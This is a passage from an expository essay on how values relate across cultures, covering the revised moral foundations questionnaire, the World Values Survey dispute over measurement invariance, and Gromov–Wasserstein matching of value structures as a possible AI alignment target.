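Atari and colleagues replaced the questionnaire. Critics had argued that "fairness" combined two ideas, so the new questionnaire divides it into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. One equality statement is "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." One proportionality statement is that people who work harder should end up with more money.

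The researchers wrote 116 statements and cut them to 50 after trials in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then surveyed 3,902 people in 19 further countries, about 205 in each, in six languages. Each sample roughly matched its country's population in characteristics such as age and gender. A final study added Canada, bringing the total to 25 populations.

After the 19-country survey, Atari and colleagues dropped 14 more statements because they were connected with more than one foundation, leaving 36, six for each foundation. When they pooled all the countries and allowed statements to load on several foundations, the six-factor model fitted very well (CFI 0.979). When they fitted a stricter model to the countries as separate groups, the CFI was 0.896, below the usual threshold. They call this strong evidence that the same six factors hold everywhere, but they tested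 the final statements on the same respondents whose answers they had used to choose them.

A few of the remaining statements still fit badly. The one about treating the body as a temple loaded more strongly on authority (0.37) than on purity (0.21), and one about loyalty in sports teams was also closer to authority than to loyalty.

To test invariance, Atari and colleagues used a statistical technique called alignment (unrelated to AI alignment). It finds a solution in which most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across groups and a few differ a lot, without requiring any to be identical. The ones that differ are then counted, and a common rule of thumb is that up to 25% is acceptable. With six statements in 19 countries, each foundation has 114 loadings and 114 intercepts.

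| Foundation | Loadings that differed | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0% | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 0% | 11.4% |
| Authority | 0% | 16.7% |
| Equality | 0% | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 0% | 24.6% |
| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% |

As with Schwartz's values, the loadings were almost all alike across countries, but many of the intercepts were not. Average purity scores ranged from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt, and of the six foundations, purity was the most strongly linked to a country's cultural distance from the United States. It was also the only foundation whose averages failed the 25% rule, so some of that gap may come from how people in different countries read the statements. The correlations between purity and other foundations are more reliable to compare because the loadings were similar. However, with about 205 people per country, the test could easily have missed small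 differences in loadings.

### How the relations varied

Because the loadings were comparable, Atari and colleagues could test whether the foundations relate to each other in the same way everywhere. They drew a network for each of the 19 countries, with the six foundations as points. A line between two points shows the connection that remains after accounting for the other four foundations. They then used an algorithm to look for clusters of foundations with especially strong connections to each other.

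American data showed the two groups of foundations that the theory describes. Among 262,629 visitors to a research website who answered the first questionnaire, care and fairness formed one cluster, with almost no connection to loyalty, authority and purity. Among 515 Americans who answered a trial version of the new questionnaire, care and equality formed one cluster, and the other four foundations, including proportionality, formed the second.

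Sixteen of the 19 other countries had a single cluster containing all six foundations. Only Ireland and New Zealand had the American pattern. Peru also had two clusters, but one of them joined equality with purity. Even in these three countries, the two clusters were moderately connected.

Atari and colleagues conclude that relations between foundations depend on culture and that the complete separation of individualizing from binding foundations is a WEIRD phenomenon. Their results fit the second conclusion only loosely, because the foundations formed a single cluster in Belgium, France and Switzerland, which are Western and rich. The American pattern appeared only in countries where people answered in English, but it did not appear in Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, where people also answered in English.

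The correlation between equality and proportionality varied too, averaging 0.21 but ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. If the true correlation were 0.21 everywhere, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07 in samples of 205 people. The actual standard deviation was 0.13, so most of the variation is probably real. This variation would matter to an AI advising on how to divide a bonus among colleagues. In the Emirates, people who care a lot about rewarding merit also tend to care about equal shares, while in Belgium the two concerns are almost unrelated.

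Authority had the strongest connections to the other foundations in 14 of the 19 countries. Loyalty had the strongest in Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. Among the 14 countries with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, care and loyalty tended to be better connected in the more distant ones (correlations of 0.76 and 0.62, respectively). These figures are based on few countries, and the networks on small samples, so the position of any one country is uncertain.

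Differences in how people use rating scales could also explain some of the results, because Atari and colleagues did not centre the answers as Schwartz does. If many people in a country rate every statement high and many others rate every statement low, all six foundations will correlate positively and may merge into one cluster. Controlling for the other foundations, as the networks do, removes only part of this effect.

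The final study, whose participants were mostly American, shows signs of such a habit. People who scored high on equality also tended to prefer distributing rewards by merit (0.42), and people who scored high on purity tended to score high on a measure of psychopathy (0.43). A readiness to agree with statements of any kind may explain part of these correlations. If that readiness varies between countries, it may also explain part of the single clusters and the high correlation in the Emirates. The data are public, so researchers could check this by centring the answers and redrawing the networks.

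### Student teachers in Ghana and other later tests

Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, examined the relations in Ghana, where nobody had tested them with the new questionnaire. They re-analysed the answers of 1,049 student teachers at one university, who took the questionnaire in English. About half were Akan, Ghana's largest ethnic group, and 79% were Christian. The sample is about five times as large as any of Atari and colleagues' 19 national samples, but it includes only young, well-educated people.

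Wild and colleagues compared four models. RMSEA, in the last column, is a measure of misfit that should be no higher than about 0.06.

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate foundations | 0.980 | 0.043 |
| Six foundations grouped into individualizing and binding | 0.978 | 0.044 |
| Two factors only | 0.958 | 0.060 |
| One factor only | 0.956 | 0.062 |

The model with six separate foundations fitted best, and grouping the foundations did not improve the fit. But a model with a single factor behind all 36 statements also came close to an acceptable fit, so the good fit of the six-foundation model is weak evidence that Ghanaians distinguish six concerns.

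The grouped model is more informative about relations between values. Its individualizing and binding groups correlated at 0.97, so they were practically the same. Five of the six foundations were very closely tied to their group (loadings above 0.90), but equality was only loosely tied to its own (0.41). The main division among these students was therefore between equality and the other foundations, not between concern for individuals and concern for groups. Students who scored higher on care also tended to score higher on loyalty and authority. Wild and colleagues similarly describe Akan ethics as a tradition in which care for others is part of belonging to a community.

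Random error is a particular problem in this sample. Reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.74 for care but 0.58 for purity. An observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.50 between care and purity would therefore appear as 0.50 × √(0.74 × 0.58), or about 0.33. Someone comparing raw correlations in Ghana with those in a country where answers were more reliable could mistake this reduction for a cultural difference. In principle, the models correct for random error, which is one reason the two groups correlated at 0.97 in the model but 0.64 in the raw scores.

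Wild and colleagues also found that the questionnaire worked the same way for men and women, including at the scalar level. This means men's and women's scores can be compared within the sample, but it does not show that Ghanaian answers are comparable with answers from elsewhere.

Other researchers have mostly examined one or two countries at a time. Wild and colleagues cite a Turkish study that supported six foundations and a British and American study that found more support for seven, with loyalty to one's group separate from loyalty to one's country. Frisari (2026), in *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2*, tested a Spanish version on 956 people. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, published a plan to survey about 1,200 Germans and compare models with six and seven foundations, as well as models that group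 the foundations and models that keep them separate. Studies like these can show whether a translation works, but researchers need to analyse the countries together to show whether the foundations relate in the same way in each.

### A shared vocabulary, but not a shared structure

Moral foundations come closest to a shared vocabulary of concerns. With the revised questionnaire, people in 19 countries answered the statements about each foundation fairly consistently, and the loadings were nearly the same in every country. A developer could reasonably use the six foundations as a checklist of what an AI should notice in a moral disagreement, such as whether a proposal harms anyone or offends someone's sense of loyalty.

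The vocabulary of moral foundations has gaps. The list has grown from five to six and may grow to seven, and Atari and colleagues name honour, liberty, honesty and ownership among the candidates their questionnaire leaves out. Purity is the least settled foundation, and Wild and colleagues cite a review that found nine different meanings of the word. Purity correlated with religiosity at 0.72 in Atari and colleagues' mostly American sample, but at only 0.19 among the Ghanaian students. The Ghanaian study measured religiosity with a single question, and most of the students called themselves very religious, which leaves little variation for purity to correlate with. Even so, an AI shouldn't assume that a concern with purity means the same thing in both places.

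The evidence for a shared structure is much weaker. The theory's main relational claim, that the foundations group into individualizing and binding ones, held in the United States, Ireland and New Zealand but not in most of the other countries tested. The revised questionnaire came close to the metric standard required for such comparisons, so poor measurement is not an obvious explanation, though differences in how people answer questionnaires might be. An AI that treated the American pattern as universal could infer that a Ghanaian who stresses loyalty and authority cares less about suffering, although the Ghanaian data suggest the opposite.

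This doesn't refute Schwartz's circle, which covers a different set of values. The design of the questionnaires may also explain part of the contrast. Atari and colleagues chose statements that kept the foundations distinct, which left the relations between them free to vary, whereas Schwartz had a predicted order in mind. A questionnaire written without any predicted order would be a harder test of the circle.

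## The World Values Survey and the dispute over comparability

Psychologists designed the questionnaires behind Schwartz's circle and the moral foundations to test their theories. The World Values Survey covers more topics, including religion, politics, family and work, and its national samples are designed to be representative. Political scientists have found a structure in its data too, but mostly in country averages, and they have argued for a decade about whether it holds for individuals within those countries.

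### A map of countries

The World Values Survey began in 1981. In each wave, interviewers question a new sample of adults in every participating country. The survey shares some of its questions with a sister project, the European Values Study. Together, the two projects surveyed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions between 2017 and 2022, according to the European Values Study's *New Dataset Versions*. The World Values Survey started its eighth wave in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*.

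Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the survey association, and Christian Welzel, its vice-president, used two dimensions to describe the differences between countries. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the dimension from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religion plays in a society. The dimension from survival to self-expression values measures how freely people plan their lives, independent of obligations to kin.

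Each dimension comes from five indicators. Those for traditional values include the importance of God, national pride and respect for authority. Those for survival values include distrust of other people and rejection of homosexuality. Inglehart and Welzel averaged the answers in each country and ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that can account for the correlations among many measures. Countries where God matters more to people also tend to have more national pride and respect for authority, so one score can summarize all three averages. According to a page at KTH, a Swedish university, the two dimensions explain more than 70% of the variation between countries.

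Each point on this map is a country, not a value as on Schwartz's map. Two countries are close together if their average answers are similar. The axes show the relations between values, because each axis groups attitudes that rise and fall together across countries.

### Relations between countries and relations between people

A relation between country averages need not hold between individuals. In an invented example, three countries have three people each, and everyone rates from 1 to 10 how important independence is in a child and how acceptable divorce is.

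| Country | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| B | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| C | 7 and 9 | 8 and 8 | 9 and 7 | 8 and 8 |

The country averages for how much people care about independence and how much they accept divorce correlate at 1. Inside each country the correlation is −1, because the people who care most about independence are the least accepting of divorce. If a researcher pools all nine people and ignores where they live, the correlation is 0.80, which matches neither the correlation between countries nor the one within them.

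An AI that had learned how these values are related across countries would expect a resident of country A who prizes independence to be accepting of divorce. But within country A, people who prize independence are less accepting of divorce, so the AI would misjudge this person by applying a relation that is correct only for comparing countries.

The gap between individual-level and country-level patterns also appears in real data, though it is less extreme. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) argue that a group of attitudes can be entirely uncorrelated among individuals and still have strong and important links at the country level. They regard this as a normal feature of culture, while their critics see it as a reason to doubt the measurements.

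### The index of emancipative values

The dispute centres on a newer measure, Welzel's index of emancipative values, which is meant to show how much people want to live free from domination and how far they grant the same freedom to others. It has four components of three questions each.

| Component | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether independence and imagination, but not obedience, are desirable in children |
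| Choice | How acceptable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are |
| Equality | Whether boys and men should come first in education, jobs and politics |
| Voice | Whether free speech and more say in government, at work and in the community should be priorities |

Few researchers had tested the index for measurement invariance. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense*, recalls that he and Hermann Dülmer tried roughly this, but answers differed so much between countries that his models never reached a solution. Alemán and Woods then tested a slightly shortened version of the index in four cultural zones and concluded that most of the survey's value measures were comparable only among a few Western countries.

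Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, ran a fuller test with all ten of Welzel's zones, which include Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the "Islamic East". The index failed even the configural test, the least demanding one. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was negative, too weak to be meaningful or indistinguishable from zero. The pattern differed even among the three zones that contain the most developed Western countries, so the problem was not limited to places far from where the survey began.

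Choice was the exception. Its three questions had high loadings in all ten zones and also passed a more lenient version of the metric and scalar tests, which tolerates small differences between countries. Sokolov followed the method's developers in deciding how much difference to tolerate. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (Sokolov, 2021) cites later simulations that support much stricter limits, so the result for choice is less secure than it first appeared.

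### Does an index need its parts to go together?

Welzel and Inglehart had already answered the test by Alemán and Woods. They argued that the index describes societies, not personalities, so whether individuals' answers correlate is irrelevant. They also argued that the index is formative. A reflective measure assumes that an underlying value causes all the answers, which should therefore correlate. A formative measure adds up its parts, so they need not correlate. For example, people accept a decathlon score even if good sprinters tend to be poor at the shot put.

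They think researchers should validate such an index by how well it predicts other things. Their value measures account for 60% to 80% of the variation between about 100 countries in economic development, cultural heritage and the performance of institutions. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a reply on Rudnev's website, Welzel (2016) complains that scholars who insist on internal coherence throw out measures with "meaningful, important and powerful" links to what those measures ought to predict.

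Sokolov disputes all of this. Welzel and Inglehart's own theory is that prosperity changes what people value, and that people with new values then act to change their institutions, so it needs measures that work for individuals. Sokolov also argues that if a future wave left out the questions on one component, researchers would probably use the other three and expect similar results. This means that they treat the components as interchangeable signs of one underlying value, not as parts that together define it, as the events define a decathlon.

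If the index is only a total, as in the formative defence, it doesn't show how autonomy, choice, equality and voice relate to one another in anyone's mind. An AI could get a score for each society from it, but not the pattern of support and conflict among a user's values.

Sokolov calls the index normative measurement because it records how far a population's answers are from the ideal of a free and equal society. That can be useful in research on democracy. But in an alignment target, it would bring back the problem that aligning to relations between values was supposed to avoid, since one end of the scale is by definition the better one.

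### Errors that whole countries share

Welzel and Inglehart expected country averages to be more trustworthy than individual answers, because individual errors cancel out. Sokolov points out that errors do not cancel out when they shift everybody's answers in the same direction, as a poor translation or a national habit of choosing the ends of the scale does. If the same habit affects two questions, the country averages on those questions will be correlated whatever people think.

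Suppose the true country averages on two values are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Now add national errors with a variance of 0.5 on each question and a correlation of 0.9 between the two questions. The errors have a covariance of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and each observed average has a variance of 1.5. The observed correlation is therefore

0.45 / 1.5 = 0.30

and all of it comes from the errors. Sokolov's own simulation suggests that under realistic conditions, such errors can make a correlation between countries twice as strong as the one between individuals. The effect depends on the errors going together more closely than the values do. Unrelated errors would weaken the correlation instead.

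This removes an advantage that relations had over averages in the moral foundations data. Such shifts leave correlations within a country unchanged, but they alter the country averages used to calculate correlations between countries. Scalar invariance is therefore necessary for a structure based on country averages, but not for one based on individuals within each country.

The size of the distortion in practice remains unclear. Sokolov could measure it only for choice, the one component he considered comparable. Countries that score higher on choice tend to have fewer people willing to fight for their country. This correlation was −0.499 in the raw averages and only slightly weaker, at −0.443, after he corrected choice for measurement error. He expects more distortion in the other components but could not estimate it because they failed the configural test.

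He also found that the index can hide which of its values predict an outcome. Across 60 countries, the full index explained 69% of the variation in a measure of effective democracy. Choice and equality alone explained 66%, and voice added nothing significant once either of them was in the model. An AI that learned only that "emancipative values" go with democracy might assume that the priority people give to free speech is as closely related to democracy as their views on the equality of women.

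### The arithmetic of lopsided answers

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2019) then criticized the invariance tests themselves, arguing in *Measurement Equivalence* that they compare things that are not comparable. As a country's average nears the end of a scale, the range of correlations that its answers can produce narrows. The index will then look incoherent in that country even if people there understand the questions well. The team, which included Inglehart, developed the argument in a 2021 article that prompted the next round of the dispute.

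The effect is easiest to see with two yes/no questions. Suppose 95 out of 100 people say yes to question 1 and 80 say yes to question 2. The answers are linked as closely as possible when everyone who says yes to question 2 also says yes to question 1.

| | Yes to question 2 | No to question 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to question 1 | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| No to question 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

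The covariance is the share of people who say yes to both, minus the share expected if the answers were unrelated:

0.80 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 0.04

Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.218 and √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.4, gives the correlation:

0.04 / (0.218 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

No arrangement of these answers can produce a higher correlation. If 55 and 40 people had said yes, also a gap of 15, the limit would have been 0.74. The limit comes from the difference between the two percentages, and a given difference lowers it more when the percentages are near 0 or 100. Two questions that both got 95% could still have a correlation of 1.

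Negative correlations are also limited, and this limit matters more for value structure. If 95% of people say yes to one value and 80% to another, at least 75% must say yes to both, so the lowest possible correlation is (0.75 − 0.76) / 0.087, or about −0.11. When nearly everybody in a country endorses two values, yes/no answers can hardly reveal a conflict between them, even if that conflict is painful in people's lives. An AI that inferred conflicts from such data would conclude that there was almost nothing to trade off.

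Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that statisticians already have models for data of this kind. These models assume that each yes or no reflects an attitude that varies by degrees, and that a person says yes when the attitude passes some threshold. They estimate the correlation between the attitudes, not between the answers. The answers in the table above are consistent with a perfect correlation between the attitudes if the threshold is lower for question 1 than for question 2, so the limit of 0.46 no longer applies.

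Sokolov's tests used an estimator designed for ordered categories and the index still failed, so it is hard to blame the whole failure on arithmetic. But such models cannot create information that the answers lack. About four people in 100 would say no to question 1 and yes to question 2 if the two questions were unrelated, and nobody would if they were perfectly related. A few careless answers could hide that difference. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter*, add that even a correct scalar model permits comparisons of group averages only for questions with several ordered answers, not for yes/no questions. The autonomy questions are yes/no questions, since people either pick a quality for children or don't.

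### Whether good predictions prove good measurement

Welzel also argues that an index that predicts democracy and development so well must be measuring something real. Meuleman and colleagues object that this argument is circular, because a correlation between countries' scores and their levels of democracy is informative only if the same score means the same thing in each country, which is the assumption in dispute.

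Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) take a middle position in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. They agree that invariance tests can mislead when the data violate the tests' assumptions, but argue that bias can also produce exactly the correlations that a theory predicts. They support this argument with two simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and the survey's data on choice, the component that had done best in Sokolov's tests.

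In Libya, for example, an overwhelming majority of respondents reject homosexuality, and the law makes same-sex relationships a crime. Fischer and colleagues suspect that some people are unwilling to approve of something illegal in front of an interviewer, so their answers exaggerate their hostility. Welzel and his co-authors reply that a repressive law is part of the culture, and that a question which separates repressive societies from tolerant ones is working as it should. Both could be right, since repression can be a real part of the culture and still make it impossible to tell what a particular Libyan thinks. An AI that took the answers at face value would attribute the official view to people who can't safely disagree with it.

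In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) defended their position against both sets of critics. They argued that a failed invariance test proves nothing when country averages are far apart, and that for emancipative values the failure does not affect how well the index predicts. Their first argument is stronger than their second. The table above shows that correlations can be weak even when the measurement is sound, but if that explains the weak correlations in some countries, mistranslation or fear among respondents could still explain them in others.

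### What the scale is for

Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025) try to settle the dispute in *The Mismeasure of Culture* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*) by considering what a scale is used for. Invariance testing grew out of concern about fairness in intelligence tests and other tests used for admissions or hiring. In those tests, a group difference unrelated to ability is a flaw, and removing it protects applicants. Researchers who compare societies, however, are looking for group differences, so a method that removes them may remove the finding.

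Kusano and colleagues re-analysed answers from 30 countries to eight statements about whether society is fair and well run. In countries such as Serbia and Lebanon, where people overwhelmingly thought it was not, the answers varied little and the statistical model fitted badly. The model reached the scalar standard only in the countries with the most varied answers, such as the United States and Denmark. Kusano and colleagues then applied the statistical alignment technique that Atari and colleagues had used on the moral foundations. The adjustment cut the standard deviation of the country scores from 0.70 to 0.14 and placed Serbia, Greece and Turkey slightly above India in satisfaction with the system. The unadjusted scores correlated at 0.60 with the quality of government, and they tracked both quality of government and social mobility better than the adjusted scores did.

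Meuleman's charge of circularity also applies here, but the results for one of the critical statements, that society needs radical restructuring, partly answer it. A national habit of agreeing with everything would push the scores for favourable and critical statements in opposite directions, yet the scores from this statement correlated even more strongly with good government (0.72). Other kinds of bias remain possible, and Kusano and colleagues decline to make general recommendations from a single scale.

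### What an AI could learn from the survey

If Sokolov and Meuleman are right, a developer should infer relations between values only from survey questions that measure the same thing in each place. For the index of emancipative values, that would leave only the questions about divorce, abortion and homosexuality. An AI trained on these would learn how attitudes on these three subjects are related, but very little about how they relate to views on free speech or the upbringing of children.

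If Welzel is right, the AI can use the whole index, but only to describe societies. It could tell a charity what to expect in a country where the charity has never worked. It should not guess a user's opinion on abortion from their opinion on free speech, because Welzel and Inglehart don't claim that the two correlate in individuals.

Welzel's argument also matters for the relational proposal, which needs a way to compare value structures across cultures. If the strength of a correlation depends on the country's average, then a difference in correlations between two countries is poor evidence that their values are organised differently. This applies to the varied networks in the moral foundations data as much as to emancipative values. In Welzel's view, the usual comparisons cannot reliably show whether two structures differ or match.

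Kusano and colleagues' distinction suggests that the choice of standard should depend on how the AI is used. The strict standard makes sense for an assistant that advises one person, because an error about the group becomes an unfair assumption about an individual. This is closer to the situation for which psychologists designed invariance tests. The looser standard may be enough for an AI that summarises public opinion for a government. Neither position supports training on everyone's answers at once without regard to country, which is the easiest method but would produce the equivalent of the 0.80 in the invented example.

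### Averages that moved apart

Between 1981 and 2022, 76 countries took part in at least two of the World Values Survey's seven waves, and 40 questions about values appeared in every wave. The countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40, most of all on questions about tolerance and obedience. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience.

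In early surveys, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. Most of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and it has slowed. Neighbouring countries have meanwhile become more alike.

This divergence fits poorly with the World Values Survey's statement that humanity as a whole is in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression". On the questions that diverged most, average answers in Asia and Africa have barely moved. The divergence is also a problem for an alignment target built from average priorities, which would suit fewer countries with each wave of the survey. A target based on the relations between values would have an advantage if those relations had stayed the same over that time.

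Across countries, the relations between values seem to have stayed roughly the same since the early 1980s. The World Values Survey Association reports that successive waves of the survey have reproduced the same two dimensions. Attitudes that went together across countries in the early waves still do, although the countries' values have moved further apart.

Relations between values across people are harder to judge, because diverging averages can change a correlation by themselves. Suppose the averages in the three invented countries were once 4, 5 and 6 on both questions and later became 2, 5 and 8, while the differences between neighbours inside each country stayed the same. In both periods the correlation would be −1 within countries and 1 between them, but across all nine people it would rise from 0 to 0.80. A developer who trained one model on the pooled answers from the early period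 and another on those from the later period would find that two seemingly unrelated values had become strongly correlated, although nobody's way of connecting them had changed.

Calculating the correlations separately in each country avoids this problem but not the one that Welzel raised. Suppose that acceptance of homosexuality in a population rises from 5% to 50%, and acceptance of divorce from 20% to 65%. The highest possible correlation between the two answers then rises from 0.46 to 0.73. Welzel and Inglehart find that emancipative values are more coherent in countries with more education and technology, which might suggest that the relations grow stronger as societies develop. Sokolov argues instead that surveys work better in such countries. To find out whether the relations themselves have changed, researchers would have to estimate the links between the underlying attitudes in each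 country and wave, using only questions that people had understood in the same way throughout.

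## Matching two value systems by their relations alone

When Schwartz and Cieciuch compared the value maps of 49 cultural groups, they matched the points by name, so tradition in one group had to fall near tradition on the pooled map. A structure-preserving mapping would be more useful if it didn't need the names, because two communities may use different words for one value or the same word for different values. This depends on how well each value can be identified from its relations to the others. If the values are evenly spaced around a circle, a mapping that pairs every value with its opposite can still match the relations in two communities perfectly.

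### Two tools that need known pairs

Procrustes analysis, which Schwartz and Cieciuch used, starts from two maps and a list of which point on one belongs with which point on the other. The columns of a matrix X hold the coordinates of the first map, and the columns of Y hold those of the second in the same order. The analysis finds the rotation or reflection P that minimises

‖X − PY‖²

which is the sum of the squared distances between each point on the first map and its partner on the turned second map. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, note that the best P has an exact formula. Multiply X by the transpose of Y, factor the result into UΣVᵀ (a standard step called singular value decomposition), and P is UVᵀ. The output is the best position for the second map and the misfit that remains.

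Representational similarity analysis, a method common in neuroscience, compares distances instead of maps. Let C_ik be the distance between values i and k in the first system and D_ik the distance between the same two values in the second. The method lists every pair of values once and calculates

r = correlation of C_ik with D_ik

Four values give six pairwise distances, and 19 values give 171. Comparing the two sets of distances produces a single number, which is 1 when they rise and fall together exactly.

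Both tools can only test a pairing that somebody has proposed. If the columns of Y are in the wrong order, Procrustes analysis will still return the best fit for that order.

### A tool that finds the pairs

Gromov–Wasserstein matching also starts from two tables of distances, C and D, but it doesn't require anyone to know which rows correspond. It looks for a table T that solves

min over T of Σ |C_ik − D_jl|² T_ij T_kl

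where i and k run over the values of the first system, and j and l over those of the second. T_ij is the amount of weight that goes from value i to value j. With four equally important values, each row and each column of T adds up to 1/4. If T pairs i with j and k with l, then the distance from i to k ought to equal the distance from j to l, and the formula penalises any difference. The output is T, along with the smallest total, which measures how far apart the two structures are.

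T can also split one value among several, so the two systems can have different numbers of values. This would suit moral systems. For example, T could match fairness in the first moral foundations questionnaire partly to equality and partly to proportionality in the revised one.

Suppose two communities' poles form identical squares, with the distances from the four invented survey respondents: 1.41 between neighbours and 2 between opposites. Pairing every pole with its namesake costs nothing, because all the distances agree. Now pair openness with self-enhancement and self-enhancement with openness, and leave the other two poles alone. Four of the six distances no longer agree, and each mismatch has a squared size of (2 − 1.41)², or about 0.34. The sum counts each mismatch twice, once in each direction, and each product T_ij T_kl is 1/16, so the total is

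8 × 0.34 / 16 ≈ 0.17

Of the 24 possible pairings, eight keep opposites opposite and have a mismatch of exactly zero. The other 16 do not, and each has a mismatch of 0.17. Correlating the distances divides the pairings the same way, with a correlation of 1 for the eight and −0.5 for the 16.

A computer can check all 24 pairings for four values, but there are 3.6 million for ten values and about 10¹⁷ for 19. Finding the best match is NP-hard, as Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport*, so no known method is both fast and certain to find the best answer in every large case. Programs instead improve a starting guess step by step. They can get stuck on a match that no small change improves, so Seyedi and colleagues run theirs from several starting points.

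### Eight ways to match a square

The eight pairings that cost nothing are the eight ways to turn or flip a square so that it lands on itself.

| Movement of the square | Self-transcendence goes to | Openness goes to | Self-enhancement goes to | Conservation goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-transcendence | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation |
| Quarter-turn | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
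| Half-turn | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Openness |
| Three-quarter turn | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Openness | Self-enhancement |
| Flip, two corners fixed | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness |
| Flip, other two corners fixed | Self-enhancement | Openness | Self-transcendence | Conservation |
| Flip, no corner fixed | Openness | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
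| Other flip, no corner fixed | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness | Self-transcendence |

The half-turn is the most troubling. An AI that used it to translate advice from one community to the other would match concern for other people's welfare with power and achievement, and love of order with a taste for novelty. All three tools would give this pairing a perfect score. A developer who reports only that a model's value structure matches a human one has therefore not ruled out that the two have opposite values.

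For n values evenly spaced around a circle, 2n pairings preserve every distance: n turns (counting the one that moves nothing) and n flips. Ten values have 20 such pairings, and 19 values have 38. Matching by relations alone therefore rules out almost all the wrong pairings, but some of the worst ones remain.

An anchor, a pairing fixed by evidence other than the relations, rules out most of the remaining pairings. If somebody establishes that conservation in one community corresponds to conservation in the other, two pairings remain. The two communities' openness poles must also correspond, because openness is the opposite of conservation, but the AI still can't tell which of the other poles is self-transcendence and which is self-enhancement. A second anchor on openness would therefore add no information, while one on a neighbour of conservation, such as self-transcendence, leaves only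 one pairing. The same is true of larger circles, so two neighbouring anchors could fix the pairing of all 19 values.

The matching depends heavily on each anchor, so a mistake in one leads to others. If the first anchor pairs conservation with openness, both of the remaining pairings are wrong, because the structure carries the error to the opposite side of the square.

### When uneven spacing breaks the tie

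No real survey produces a perfect square or circle, and irregularities can show which value is which. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) study when two machine-learning models' different representations of the same data can be matched without any known pairs. They prove that the true mapping is the only one that fits if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning no rearrangement that keeps all the distances and the distribution of the data the same. Each symmetry produces another mapping that fits equally well.

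Syrota and colleagues use the example of data on a sphere. If the data cover the sphere evenly, any rotation fits. If they gather around one point, rotations about that point still fit, as do some reflections. Adding a second, smaller cluster leaves only one reflection that fits besides the correct match, and adding a third cluster off the mirror plane rules out that reflection too. They also prove that an arbitrarily small change to the data can break every symmetry, and that a small enough change cannot create one. With exact distances, therefore, the relations alone would be enough to identify the values in almost any irregular value structure.

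However, the irregularities found in surveys may not rule out every wrong pairing. Rudnev and colleagues found that in many countries conservation tends to go with self-transcendence, and openness with self-enhancement, which stretches the square into a rectangle. If the short sides are 1.2 long, the long sides 1.6 and the diagonals still 2, four of the eight pairings fail. The half-turn still works, because a rectangle turned upside down is the same rectangle.

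The two ends of the rectangle have to differ to rule out the half-turn. Suppose conservation and self-transcendence are 1.2 apart in both communities, while openness and self-enhancement are 1.3 apart. The half-turn then fits slightly worse than the true pairing. But in a sample of about 200 people, the size of Atari and colleagues' national samples, chance typically shifts a distance of this length by about 0.05 in each community, so an irregularity of 0.1 could easily disappear or reverse. Even with exact data, one of the other flips would still fit perfectly, and ruling it out would require a further irregularity.

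The closer a community's values come to an evenly spaced circle, the harder it is to tell from their relations which value is which. Centring the ratings made the circles rounder in Borg and Bardi's samples, so it may also make values harder to match without their names.

The theorem also assumes that both models represent data from the same source, but two communities may differ in exactly the respect that breaks the tie. The formula allows unequal weights, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest using word frequencies as weights when matching languages. For values, the obvious weights are how important people consider them, but using these repeats the mistake of matching by rankings. With the village's and the port's average ratings as weights, the only pairing with zero mismatch breaks the tie but wrongly matches the village's conservation with the port's openness.

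### Adding outside evidence to the match

*Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (Demetci, Redko and colleagues, 2023) describes the same weakness in images. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down produces a 9 but leaves the distances between the points of ink unchanged, so Gromov–Wasserstein matching cannot tell the two digits apart. In the paper's test on two collections of handwritten digits, the method also confused 6 with 2, probably because one is close to a mirror image of the other. Adding a second term that compares the pixels themselves made the confusion less common.

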